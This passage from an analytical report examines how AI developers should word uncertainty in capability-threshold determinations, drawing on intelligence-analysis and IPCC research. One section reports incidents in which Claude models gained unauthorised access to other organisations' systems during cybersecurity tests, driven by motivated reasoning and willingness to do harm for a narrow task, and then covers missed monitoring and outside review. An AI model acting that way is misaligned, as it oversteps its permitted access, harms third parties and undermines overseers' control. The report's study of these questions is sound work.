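where q is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a verbal band and scored it again. Under Directive 203, for example, a forecast of 22 per cent falls in the "unlikely" band of 20 to 45 and becomes 32.5. The table shows how much the average score worsened, for everybody and for the "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent of performers each year.

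| What rounding leaves | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven terms | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two bands, like "we judge" or its absence | 31.4% worse | 562.0% worse |

The best forecasters clearly lost the most, but the superforecasters' percentages look so large partly because their original errors were small and a few questions inflate the averages. Their median loss with two bands was 142 per cent.

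Using Directive 203's terms reduces ordinary forecasters' accuracy by less than 1 per cent. On this evidence, a good seven-term scale has little wrong with it provided that readers understand the terms, but the previous experiments give reason to doubt that they do. The evidence against the coarser phrases is much stronger. When Anthropic wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", it used the kind of phrase that Friedman and colleagues treated as having two bands. Such a phrase implies that the statement is more likely true than false and gives no further indication of probability.

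The small average loss also hides a problem at the bottom of the scale. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The Brier score gives little weight to rounding errors that matter a great deal for catastrophic thresholds. Rounding a probability p to q adds (q − p)² to the expected score. Rounding 22 per cent to 32.5 per cent therefore adds about 0.011, while rounding 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the midpoint of "almost no chance", adds 0.0004, about 28 times less. But if a safeguard is worth its price only when the chance of crossing the threshold is above 2 per cent, rounding 1 per cent to 3 reverses the decision to adopt it, and rounding 22 per cent to 32.5 does not affect it.

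Assessors need to be skilled to benefit from precision at low probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues analysed forecasts of 14 per cent or less, rounding them to seven equal bands made the superforecasters' average score 86 per cent worse. For the whole group, rounding improved the median score slightly, and by 7.5 per cent under a scoring rule that penalises misplaced near-certainty more heavily. Many people who said "2 per cent" evidently should have given a higher probability.

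Threshold determinations differ from these forecasts in two other ways. Every forecasting question had an answer that a judge could record, but the question of whether a model can significantly help a novice make a chemical weapon may never get one. The forecasts were also made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, while a determination concerns what a model can do now. Friedman and colleagues expect people to find the present easier to judge than the future, although they had no data to test this.

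### How numbers affect decisions and trust

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, when they received numerical assessments instead of verbal ones. Officials have often worried about the opposite, that numbers would make decision-makers reckless by sounding scientific. Using numbers did make the professionals more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who were poor at it. Overconfidence among assessors therefore seems to be a greater danger than recklessness among readers, and a developer can address it by training its assessors and scoring their estimates.

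People given a numerical range may wait for more information when it would be better to act. Dhami and Mandel's review describes an experiment in which people received a best estimate with a range around it, and nearly half chose to wait for better information even though waiting was costly. A board told "20 to 40 per cent" could likewise put off a decision on safeguards until the next trial's results arrive. The developer should therefore state in the determination what it will do in the meantime.

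Companies may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review reports that readers initially found people equally knowledgeable and trustworthy whether they expressed uncertainty in words, precise numbers or ranges. Readers do take a range, especially a wide one, as a sign that the writer is "not sure", but that is the right impression for a near-threshold determination. The trust comparison was only between formats, so it doesn't show whether a company would earn more trust by admitting no uncertainty. Readers may also judge a company more harshly when it admits uncertainty about its own product.

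The choice between words and numbers also affects trust once the outcome is known. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared forecasters who used words with forecasters who used numbers. When an event they had given a low probability happened anyway, the forecasters who had used numbers kept more credibility. When it didn't happen, those who had used words were more credible. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. "Unlikely" sounds like a denial, while "20 per cent" openly leaves room for the other outcome. A developer that calls a crossing "unlikely" will therefore look slightly better if the model turns out to be below the threshold, and worse if somebody later shows that it was above.

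Dhami and Mandel report that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers, and that both writers and readers tend to prefer numbers when the stakes are high. So a writer's preference for words is poor evidence that words will suit the reader.

### The false-precision dispute

The oldest objection to numbers, raised by the "poets" among Sherman Kent's colleagues, is that they make a guess look like a measurement. The US National Intelligence Council avoided them for this reason in 2007, writing that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, has asked what distinguishes a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The tournament data are a good answer to his question, since rounding away the finer distinctions people drew across thousands of forecasts made those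 forecasts less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real" but that using too few categories discards what the most accurate forecasters believe.

"12.4 per cent" would be absurd for any threshold determination, and the finding about forecasts near zero shows that false precision does occur. But this objection applies only to stating more digits than the assessors can support. A range such as "somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent" is as vague as the evidence requires. Using a word doesn't avoid the difficulty, because "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent on Directive 203's scale, and leaving out the figures only makes that harder to see. Experience also suggests that the discomfort with numbers fades. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts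 wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because the figures looked like scientific measurements, then became used to the figures and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

Critics also argue that the public will misuse numbers, particularly people who are bad at arithmetic, but such people struggle with words too. Wintle and colleagues and Mandel and Irwin both found that less numerate readers' interpretations of likelihood terms were further from the official meanings. Dhami and Mandel (2021) reply in *Words or numbers?* that training and practice can reduce the drawbacks of numbers, whereas the drawbacks of words are inherent.

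This part of the objection has more substance, because ranges do cause misreadings of their own. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review describes some people who take the top of a range as the correct value and others who base their decision only on the bottom. Mandel and Irwin add that readers tend to interpret a range in line with what they already believe. If an AI determination gave "5 to 30 per cent", the company's critics might quote 30 and its investors 5. Giving a best estimate along with the two ends adds only a few words and reduces this variation, according to research that Mandel and Irwin cite.

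The most philosophical complaint is that a one-off judgement has no frequency on which to base a probability. A coin can be tossed many times and land heads in half of them, but a particular model either crosses CB-1 or doesn't. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that unique events could have probabilities. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that its probability depends on which other events one groups it with. The tournament offers a practical answer, because researchers could pool its one-off questions and check whether events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time.

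That answer only partly applies to thresholds, because many determinations never get a clear result to score them against. A developer can address this to some extent by also giving probabilities for things it will find out, such as the outcome of a planned laboratory trial. The complaint applies equally to words, because somebody who thinks that a crossing has no probability can't justifiably call it "unlikely".

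### A recommended format

The experiments support sentences such as "We put the chance that this version of the model crosses CB-1 at about 30 per cent (range 25 to 40 per cent), which is 'unlikely' on the Directive 203 scale."

The number comes first because, as Dhami and Mandel's review reports, forecasters who put the word before the figure lost more credibility after an error than those who put the figure first. The statement includes a best estimate because people misread ranges given alone, and a range because an estimate alone would overstate what the assessors know. The document should explain once what the range represents, for instance the spread of the assessors' individual estimates, since readers can't tell from the figures. Rounding to the nearest five points is usually fine in the middle of the scale, but estimates near zero need smaller steps. About three-quarters of the tournament's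 forecasts were multiples of five, though the forecasters weren't told to round.

The probability word is the least useful part of a confidence statement, and Mandel and Irwin would leave it out, but there is a modest case for keeping it. When directors and journalists retell the determination aloud, they will tend to use words, and the developer's word is better than one they invent. The word also connects the report to earlier ones that used the same scale. But it should never appear without its number, even in the summary or the press release, because few readers will look for the number elsewhere.

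Words alone are defensible in a few situations. As the IPCC's guidance allows, a developer can state a settled matter as fact, and assessors who can't give a probability can describe the evidence instead. Dhami and Mandel accept that words suit most everyday conversation, and an engineer who tells a colleague that a model "probably won't" pass a minor test doesn't need to give a percentage.

The choice between a word and a number is harder when every probability the word covers would lead to the same action. If a developer is already applying all the CB-1 safeguards, its board may not need to know whether "likely" means 60 or 75 per cent, because the safeguards stay in place either way. But the board will need the number if somebody finds a way round the filters or the company proposes to relax them, and it is much easier to publish the number at the start than to reconstruct it months later.

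## Reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the likelihood

The strength of the evidence behind an estimate matters a great deal when a board is deciding whether to test further, how long to keep a precaution in place, or whether to do something it can't undo, such as publishing the model's weights. It makes little difference if the board has to make one decision today and will never learn more, because a 30 per cent chance is the same whether the estimate comes from a large trial or a hunch.

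Suppose a safeguard costs 20 units and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the model crosses the threshold. The safeguard is worth adopting when the chance of a crossing is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent the board should adopt it, because the expected loss without it is 30 units. Now suppose someone proposes another trial.

If the 30 per cent estimate comes from strong evidence, the trial might move it to 27 or 33. The board would adopt the safeguard after either result, so the trial would not change this decision.

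If the 30 per cent comes from almost no evidence, the trial might move the estimate to 5 or to 80. The possible new estimates have to average out at the present one, so the assessors must think the low result twice as likely as the high one (2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 80 = 30). After a low result, the board can drop the safeguard and accept an expected loss of 5. After a high one, it pays 20. The average cost is

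2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 20 = 10,

compared with 20 if nobody runs the trial. The board should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 units for it, half the price of the safeguard, and should keep the safeguard on until the results arrive. Directors who see only "30 per cent" can't tell which of these positions they are in.

### The IPCC's method

Under the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, IPCC authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type (theory, data, models or expert judgement, for example), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion. The authors then rate the degree of agreement as "low", "medium" or "high", and explain both ratings in a passage called a traceable account.

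For CB-1, the evidence might be a virology exam, a session in which experts probe the model, and a laboratory trial with novices. Three exams on the same textbook knowledge would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Agreement is low if the specialists who have read all the results interpret them differently.

Authors then combine the two ratings into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams with the same ratings may choose different levels. The guidance also warns against reading the level as a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean 50 per cent. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, which would surely include a threshold for catastrophic weapons, and should explain why they are presenting them.

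When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings without a confidence level. Whether they may state a likelihood depends on what they know about the quantity in question.

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood, or nobody can measure them | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of an effect but not its size | A confidence level where possible |
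| The order of magnitude | A confidence level where possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range where possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

This scheme is hard to apply to determinations near a threshold. It calls for giving the likelihood of an event, such as a crossing, only with high confidence, but the tests are often ambiguous. A developer that followed the rule strictly would have to withhold the likelihood when its board most needed it. However, the guidance's rule on omitting the confidence level implies that authors may give a likelihood with lower confidence if they say so, and IPCC reports sometimes do this. Developers should do the same for near-threshold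 determinations.

They should also follow the IPCC in rating each finding separately from the findings it depends on. There may be robust evidence that a model passes a set of proxy tasks, but only limited evidence that a model that passes them could help with a real weapon. A single "medium confidence" rating for the whole determination would hide that difference. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest having each team member write down an assessment before the group discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

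### Directive 203's method

In Directive 203, ODNI expects analysts to state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. The directive has no rule for withholding a likelihood. Analysts' confidence may reflect the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the topic. They should also name the causes of the uncertainty, explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions, and, where appropriate, list indicators that would change the judgement.

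An analyst must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have high confidence that the model is unlikely to cross CB-1" breaks this rule. A hurried director could take it to mean that a crossing is very unlikely, when the writer meant only that the evidence for a 30 per cent chance is good. This statement follows the rule: "The model is unlikely to cross CB-1 (about 30 per cent). Our confidence in this estimate is low, because nobody has run a trial with novices."

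Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, describe the rule's origin in a paper that ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request. Senior readers had complained that they were confused when assessments gave the likelihood and the strength of the evidence in the same sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told those writing the President's daily briefing and joint estimates to use separate statements, and the directive extended this to all agencies in 2015.

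In another of the paper's examples, an analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and claim moderate confidence, but pairing "almost certainly" with low confidence makes no sense. Under the averaging rule from the trial example, an estimate of 97 per cent can have at most a 6 per cent chance of falling to 50 or below when new evidence arrives. Someone with hardly any evidence should expect large revisions, so their estimate should not be that high. Likewise, a developer about to write "almost no chance of crossing" with "low confidence" should usually raise the probability instead.

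### How confidence levels fare in use

Even IPCC authors don't keep confidence and likelihood separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists working on the sixth assessment and its special reports, 210 to 247 of whom answered each question about assigning confidence levels. As the guidance intends, they chose higher levels when evidence and agreement were stronger, though evidence influenced them slightly more. But only 12 per cent declined to give a confidence level when the survey described low evidence and low agreement, even though authors should give none in that case.

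The same scientists translated combinations such as "very unlikely with medium confidence" into probability ranges. The IPCC's "very unlikely" means 0 to 10 per cent at any confidence level. When the survey paired a term with high confidence, 50 per cent of the scientists' ranges for "likely" and 42 per cent of those for "very unlikely" fell inside the IPCC's range. With medium confidence, the figures dropped to 18 and 20 per cent. The scientists' ranges also became a few points wider, and both ends moved towards 50 per cent.

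This is partly reasonable, since a person who hears that the evidence is middling has grounds to doubt a 10 per cent ceiling. But readers then have to guess how much the confidence level should change the likelihood. A board that reads "very unlikely to cross CB-1 (medium confidence)" may well think the chance is above 10 per cent, whether or not the assessors meant that. Kause and colleagues didn't test stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, or printing the terms' ranges alongside them, so it isn't clear how much either would help.

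Use of the guidance also differed by field. In the survey, 81 per cent of physical scientists reported following it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so their figure is rough. AI developers should still expect similar differences, because a single determination can draw on biologists, security specialists and machine-learning researchers.

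US intelligence agencies had a more basic problem, according to the paper that ODNI released, because the directive never defined its confidence levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria for each. All put source quality first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Different agencies could therefore assign different levels based on the same fact. Many analysts seemed to default to "moderate". Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, nearly four years after the rule on separate sentences took effect.

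That account draws on guidance documents and internal discussions, and the researchers did not count how often analysts used each level. But the pattern is plausible, because "moderate" is the safest choice for a writer who has no definition to follow. The researchers asked colleagues whether the agencies should improve the guidance, rebuild the levels, replace them or do nothing.

An AI developer can avoid much of this by saying what would change its estimate. "A laboratory trial due in March could move this estimate below 10 per cent or above 60" is more useful to a board than "moderate confidence", because it helps the directors decide whether to wait for the trial or pay for another. It also gives outsiders something to check in March. A developer that also wants to keep confidence levels should publish a definition for each. It might reserve "high" for determinations backed by at least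 two independent kinds of test, one of them involving real novices.

### A range of probabilities

A range shows the strength of the evidence on the same scale as the likelihood, so the reader doesn't need a separate set of terms for it. "28 to 32 per cent" suggests strong evidence, and "5 to 70 per cent" suggests very little. The format recommended in the previous section already includes a range.

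The main danger is that a range built from assessors' estimates measures how much they agree and may not reflect how strong the evidence is. Five assessors relying on the same flawed test results could easily all give estimates between 28 and 32 per cent. The width also depends on how sure the assessors want to be that the range is right. Anyone can be nearly certain that a probability lies between 1 and 90 per cent, so a developer could truthfully claim high confidence in a range that is too wide to use. The note explaining the range should therefore also name the evidence, as in "the spread of six assessors' estimates, all based on the same two tests".

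### Belief and plausibility

Another proposal is to replace the single probability with two figures. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls them belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a statement. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it. If C is the evidence for, N the evidence against and I the ignorance left over, so that C + N + I = 1, then

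belief = C, plausibility = 1 − N = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

Lohn explains this with a six-sided die. Somebody has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the others. At least one side has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between these two values is due to the three unseen sides. If those sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

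Suppose that making a certain weapon takes six steps and that a novice is equally likely to get stuck at each of them. The model crosses the threshold if it can help with the step where the novice gets stuck. Testers have tried three steps, and the model helped with one and failed at two. The other three are too dangerous to test. The belief that the model crosses the threshold is 1/6, or 17 per cent, and the plausibility is 4/6, or 67 per cent. If the testers find safe substitutes for two more steps and the model fails at both, the belief stays at 17 per cent while the plausibility falls to 2/6, or 33 per cent. The probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Real evidence doesn't come in six equal parts, so assessors would have to judge the weights themselves.

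These figures clearly separate the two kinds of "30 per cent" from the start of this section.

| Evidence | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Almost none | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 3% | 93% | 30% |

Reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the likelihood can also help to locate a disagreement. Lohn takes two groups that estimated the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent, and shows that both could hold the same belief of 0.05 per cent. They would then disagree about the evidence against extinction and about how much is unknown. Two assessors who disagree about CB-1 might similarly agree on what the tests have shown and differ only on how much the missing tests matter.

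The method becomes much harder to defend once a developer has to combine several assessors' figures. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe and assign the remaining percentages to certainty that none will happen. Two standard rules combine these figures differently. Dempster's rule gives about 4 per cent for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives 3 per cent for belief and 32 per cent for plausibility. A company could thus report a plausibility of either 4 or 32 per cent, depending on which rule it used. Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, whereas a developer's assessors have usually read the same test results. There is a third method for that case, but Lohn concedes that having several techniques with such varied results is an important shortcoming.

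It is also unclear whether readers would understand the terms. Lohn had not seen anyone apply the method to AI risk, and notes that analysts have had far more practice with probabilities. Readers could mistake "belief: 17 per cent" for an ordinary estimate, and critics could quote "plausibility: 67 per cent" as the company's forecast. Lohn, however, thinks large plausibility figures could be useful because they might prompt stronger action.

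Developers can get most of the benefit without the figures. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. A developer could answer each question in one sentence of its determination. A developer that found no evidence of a crossing would then have to say whether it had good evidence against one or had just not looked very hard.

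### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A rule-out is a claim of the same kind. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much a reader should trust a safety case.

Barrett and colleagues compare assessing confidence in a determination to judging a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been wrong one time in twenty. The forecast is "sunny", and the confidence in it is 95 per cent. An AI developer usually has no such record for its threshold determinations, so they estimate confidence from the parts of the argument, using a method called Assurance 2.0. Assessors give a probability to each claim that rests directly on evidence, then combine these to get a probability for the main claim.

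One part of Barrett and colleagues' example is the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims, to which they assign illustrative confidences of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Multiplying the three gives 43 per cent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (40 + 10 + 20 = 70), which leaves 30 per cent.

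Overall confidence falls quickly as an argument gains components. For a fragment with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that 95 per cent confidence overall would require about 99.3 per cent in each, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 90 per cent confidence in each, overall confidence would be about 48 per cent. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3 per cent on claims about uncertain matters such as future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. Their calculation assumes that every component must hold and that the components are independent. An argument with several separate routes to the same conclusion could support higher confidence.

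"Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases" concluded that numerical confidence is hard to produce, though trying to produce it can improve the safety argument. To make the estimates more reproducible, the paper used AI models as the expert panel. This allows repeated runs to be compared, but the models may make the same mistake each time.

A board could also misread 43 per cent confidence in a rule-out as a 57 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The figure describes the strength of the argument for the rule-out, and a model can fall short of the threshold even when that argument is flawed. A developer should always print the likelihood of a crossing beside it.

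Two other ideas in the paper are easier to adopt. The first is that a developer can often choose between a strong claim with less support and a weaker claim with more. If "the model does not cross CB-1" is hard to defend, the developer may still have good support for "the chance that it crosses CB-1 is below 20 per cent", and a board can use that claim.

The other idea is to list the doubts. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to reason towards the conclusion they want, so they recommend appointing challengers inside and outside the company to look for ways the argument could fail. In an example they mention, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no strong wish to find the system safe. If nobody can settle whether a doubt is sound, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that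 claim, up to the main one. Many rule-outs near a threshold would fail this test, which is a fair result. The developer could then publish the unresolved doubts alongside the likelihood, so that a board would know what to ask about next.

### When uncertainty moves the rating

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that models act against what their developer or society would accept. The rating describes a level of risk rather than a capability threshold, but the change raises the same question of how to report weaker evidence.

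Anthropic's argument had eight main claims, including that harm from known misalignment was low and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company thought these claims still supported "very low" but chose "low" as a precaution because its overall uncertainty had grown.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the four incidents behind this uncertainty, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts containing the fourth incident,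 from January, which Anthropic reported in September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

A reader who sees only the new adjective can't tell whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less sure of what it knew. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives the first interpretation in its headline, although the story mentions the incidents. The company should retrain the models or restrict what they can do if they are more dangerous, but improve its monitoring and bring in outside reviewers if it is less certain about them. A return to "very low" would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean safer models or only a longer period without surprises.

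The incidents were evidence of both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, so the new information was largely that they could lead to real intrusions without anyone at the company noticing for months.

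There is a good case for letting this move the rating. Suppose an argument for safety is sound with probability s, that the risk is r₁ if it is sound, and that the risk is r₂ if it isn't. The overall risk is then

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂.

Let r₁ be 0.01 per cent and r₂ be 2 per cent. If s is 99 per cent, the overall risk is about 0.03 per cent. If an embarrassing incident reduces s to 90 per cent, the risk rises to about 0.21 per cent, seven times higher, even though the models haven't changed. A company that kept its rating at "very low" because each step of its argument still looked right would be ignoring the chance that the argument was wrong. Mowshowitz agreed with "low" for this reason. He also pointed out that one of the eight claims put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low". The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so on a literal reading the argument had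 never supported "very low".

Anthropic was therefore right to change the rating, but it should have given the reason alongside it. Two sentences would have been enough: "If our argument is sound, the risk is very low. We are less sure than in our last report that it is sound, because our monitoring missed several real intrusions, so we rate the risk low." Anthropic (2025) had come close to this in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, where it called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible" and separately said it was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals.

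If an estimate for CB-1 rises because a test turned out to be faulty, the note explaining the change should include that reason, or readers will assume that the model improved.

Defined terms would also help. Cotra (2026) complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's list of claims was structured, but some of the claims used "somewhat unlikely", which is on neither the IPCC's scale nor Directive 203's.

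In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk separately from the strength of the evidence. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May about the automated-research section of the February report.

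A director could do much more with this than with "low". Because the reassurance comes from limited capabilities, it will weaken as the models improve, even if nothing goes wrong. And if Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, another "low" in the next report would be only weak evidence that the risk had stayed low. In any determination, a developer learns little from its tests, however many it runs, if a model over the threshold would probably have produced the same results.

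Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so "far from adequate" applies to the evidence presented there, and Anthropic may have had better evidence that it left out. Anthropic also had the power to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For the automated-research section, METR had extensive non-public data in addition to the report. Reviewers should state what they had access to, because "we found the evidence inadequate" means something different when the reviewers have seen all of it.

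## Wording a determination when the model may already be over the threshold

A developer with a worrying test result and thin evidence still has to publish something, and a common choice is to write that it "cannot rule out" a crossing. To rule one out, the assessors must judge its probability to be below some level. If p is the probability that the model crosses the threshold and r is that level, then

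ruled out: p < r

cannot rule out: p ≥ r.

If a developer rules out a crossing only when its probability is below 1 per cent, then saying it can't rule one out is consistent with any probability from 1 to 100 per cent. Developers rarely publish this cutoff, so readers don't know where the range starts. Two companies that both estimate a 4 per cent chance of a crossing could make opposite announcements if one uses a cutoff of 5 per cent and the other uses 1 per cent.

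A developer can also end up saying it "cannot rule out" a capability simply because it has little evidence. Suppose 30 novices try a proxy task with the model's help and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 10 per cent, this would still happen about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). The trial is therefore decent evidence against success rates above 10 per cent and weak evidence against lower ones. Similar evidence against rates above 1 per cent would take about 300 straight failures, since 0.99^300 is about 5 per cent. A developer that runs only small trials therefore cannot rule out low success rates, however weak its model is.

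When a company says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, readers may assume it thinks a crossing improbable, because otherwise it would have used a stronger phrase. They probably don't take the phrase to mean "somewhere between 1 and 100 per cent". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) discusses a similar inference in forecasts that give only one end of a range. "At least 1.5 degrees" of warming could literally mean 5 degrees, but by the rules of conversation it implies a figure close to 1.5, because a speaker with a much larger rise in mind would have named a higher minimum.

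The US National Intelligence Council's definition, mentioned earlier, supports that reading. In the Council's 2007 estimate on Iran, which CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* reprints, analysts judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran had not obtained enough material for a nuclear weapon. In the next sentence, they wrote that they could not rule out that Iran had acquired a weapon, or enough material for one, from abroad. Anyone who read both sentences knew which way the analysts leaned. If an AI developer publishes only that it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, readers have to guess which way the developer leans.

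"Cannot rule out" is close to what Sherman Kent wanted "possible" to mean in *Words of Estimative Probability*. He argued that the word should carry no odds, since any horse in a race can possibly win, "even the one with three legs". He wanted to keep it for important matters whose chances analysts can't estimate, as a signal to make contingency plans, and he warned that using it too often would dull the reader. By his standard, "cannot rule out" is acceptable only when the assessors have no estimate, and is otherwise evasive.

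### Which way a phrase points

Two phrases can describe the same probability but draw readers' attention to opposite outcomes, a property Teigen and Brun call directionality. A positive phrase, such as "some possibility", draws attention to the event happening, and a negative one, such as "quite uncertain", to it not happening. Researchers can test for directionality by asking people to finish a sentence. People complete "She has a chance of winning because..." with reasons why she might win, and "It is uncertain that she will win because..." with reasons why she might lose.

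In one experiment, Teigen and Brun described a patient who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Some participants read that there was "some possibility" the treatment would help, and nearly all of them said they would recommend it. Others read that it was "quite uncertain" the treatment would help, and only a third recommended it. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 per cent. Among participants who received only a number, 58 per cent recommended the treatment.

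"Cannot rule out" is probably a positive phrase, despite its two negatives. People would naturally finish "We cannot rule out that the model crosses the threshold, because..." with a worrying test result, and "We have not established that the model crosses the threshold, because..." with the things the model failed to do. A developer could honestly use either sentence for a 30 per cent chance, but a board would probably be readier to approve safeguards after the first. Kent noticed a similar problem with "unlikely". He considered a 30 per cent chance of something important highly significant, and feared that calling it unlikely would sound far more dismissive than the analyst intended.

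The migraine experiment concerned an imaginary patient and a hoped-for result, so the effect on directors weighing an unwanted result may be smaller or larger. It does suggest why the phrase appeals to safety staff, who want people to act on a modest probability. But a phrase that works this way implies a recommendation that nobody has stated or defended. People who saw the number were split, and Teigen's review takes this as a sign that numbers are more ambiguous than words about what to do. That is a disadvantage only if the number stands alone. A developer can give the probability in one sentence and the action in the next, so that the board can disagree with either.

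Directionality also affects how readers combine reports. If two financial analysts both call a profit "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely", but if both call it "not completely certain", people lower their estimate. So if a developer and an outside evaluator both write that they "cannot rule out" a crossing, readers might well think it more probable than either of them does, even if both looked at the same tests.

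Readers may also suspect that cautious wording is a form of politeness. Teigen describes research on doctors who say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and on patients who often realise that the doctor is softening the news. A company announcing that its own product may be dangerous has an obvious motive to do the same. Readers who suspect this will assume the danger is more likely than the company says, and the company can't control how much more likely they assume it is.

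Replacing "cannot rule out" with a negative term from a likelihood scale, such as "unlikely", also has a drawback. Wintle and colleagues found that readers' estimates varied more, and matched the official ranges less well, for negative terms than for positive ones such as "likely". This is another reason to put the number in the sentence.

### OpenAI's statements on Astra

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI described one determination in four different ways within four weeks. The determination was about whether its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack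 on a well-protected target from start to finish. OpenAI had placed its previous models no higher than High, the level below.

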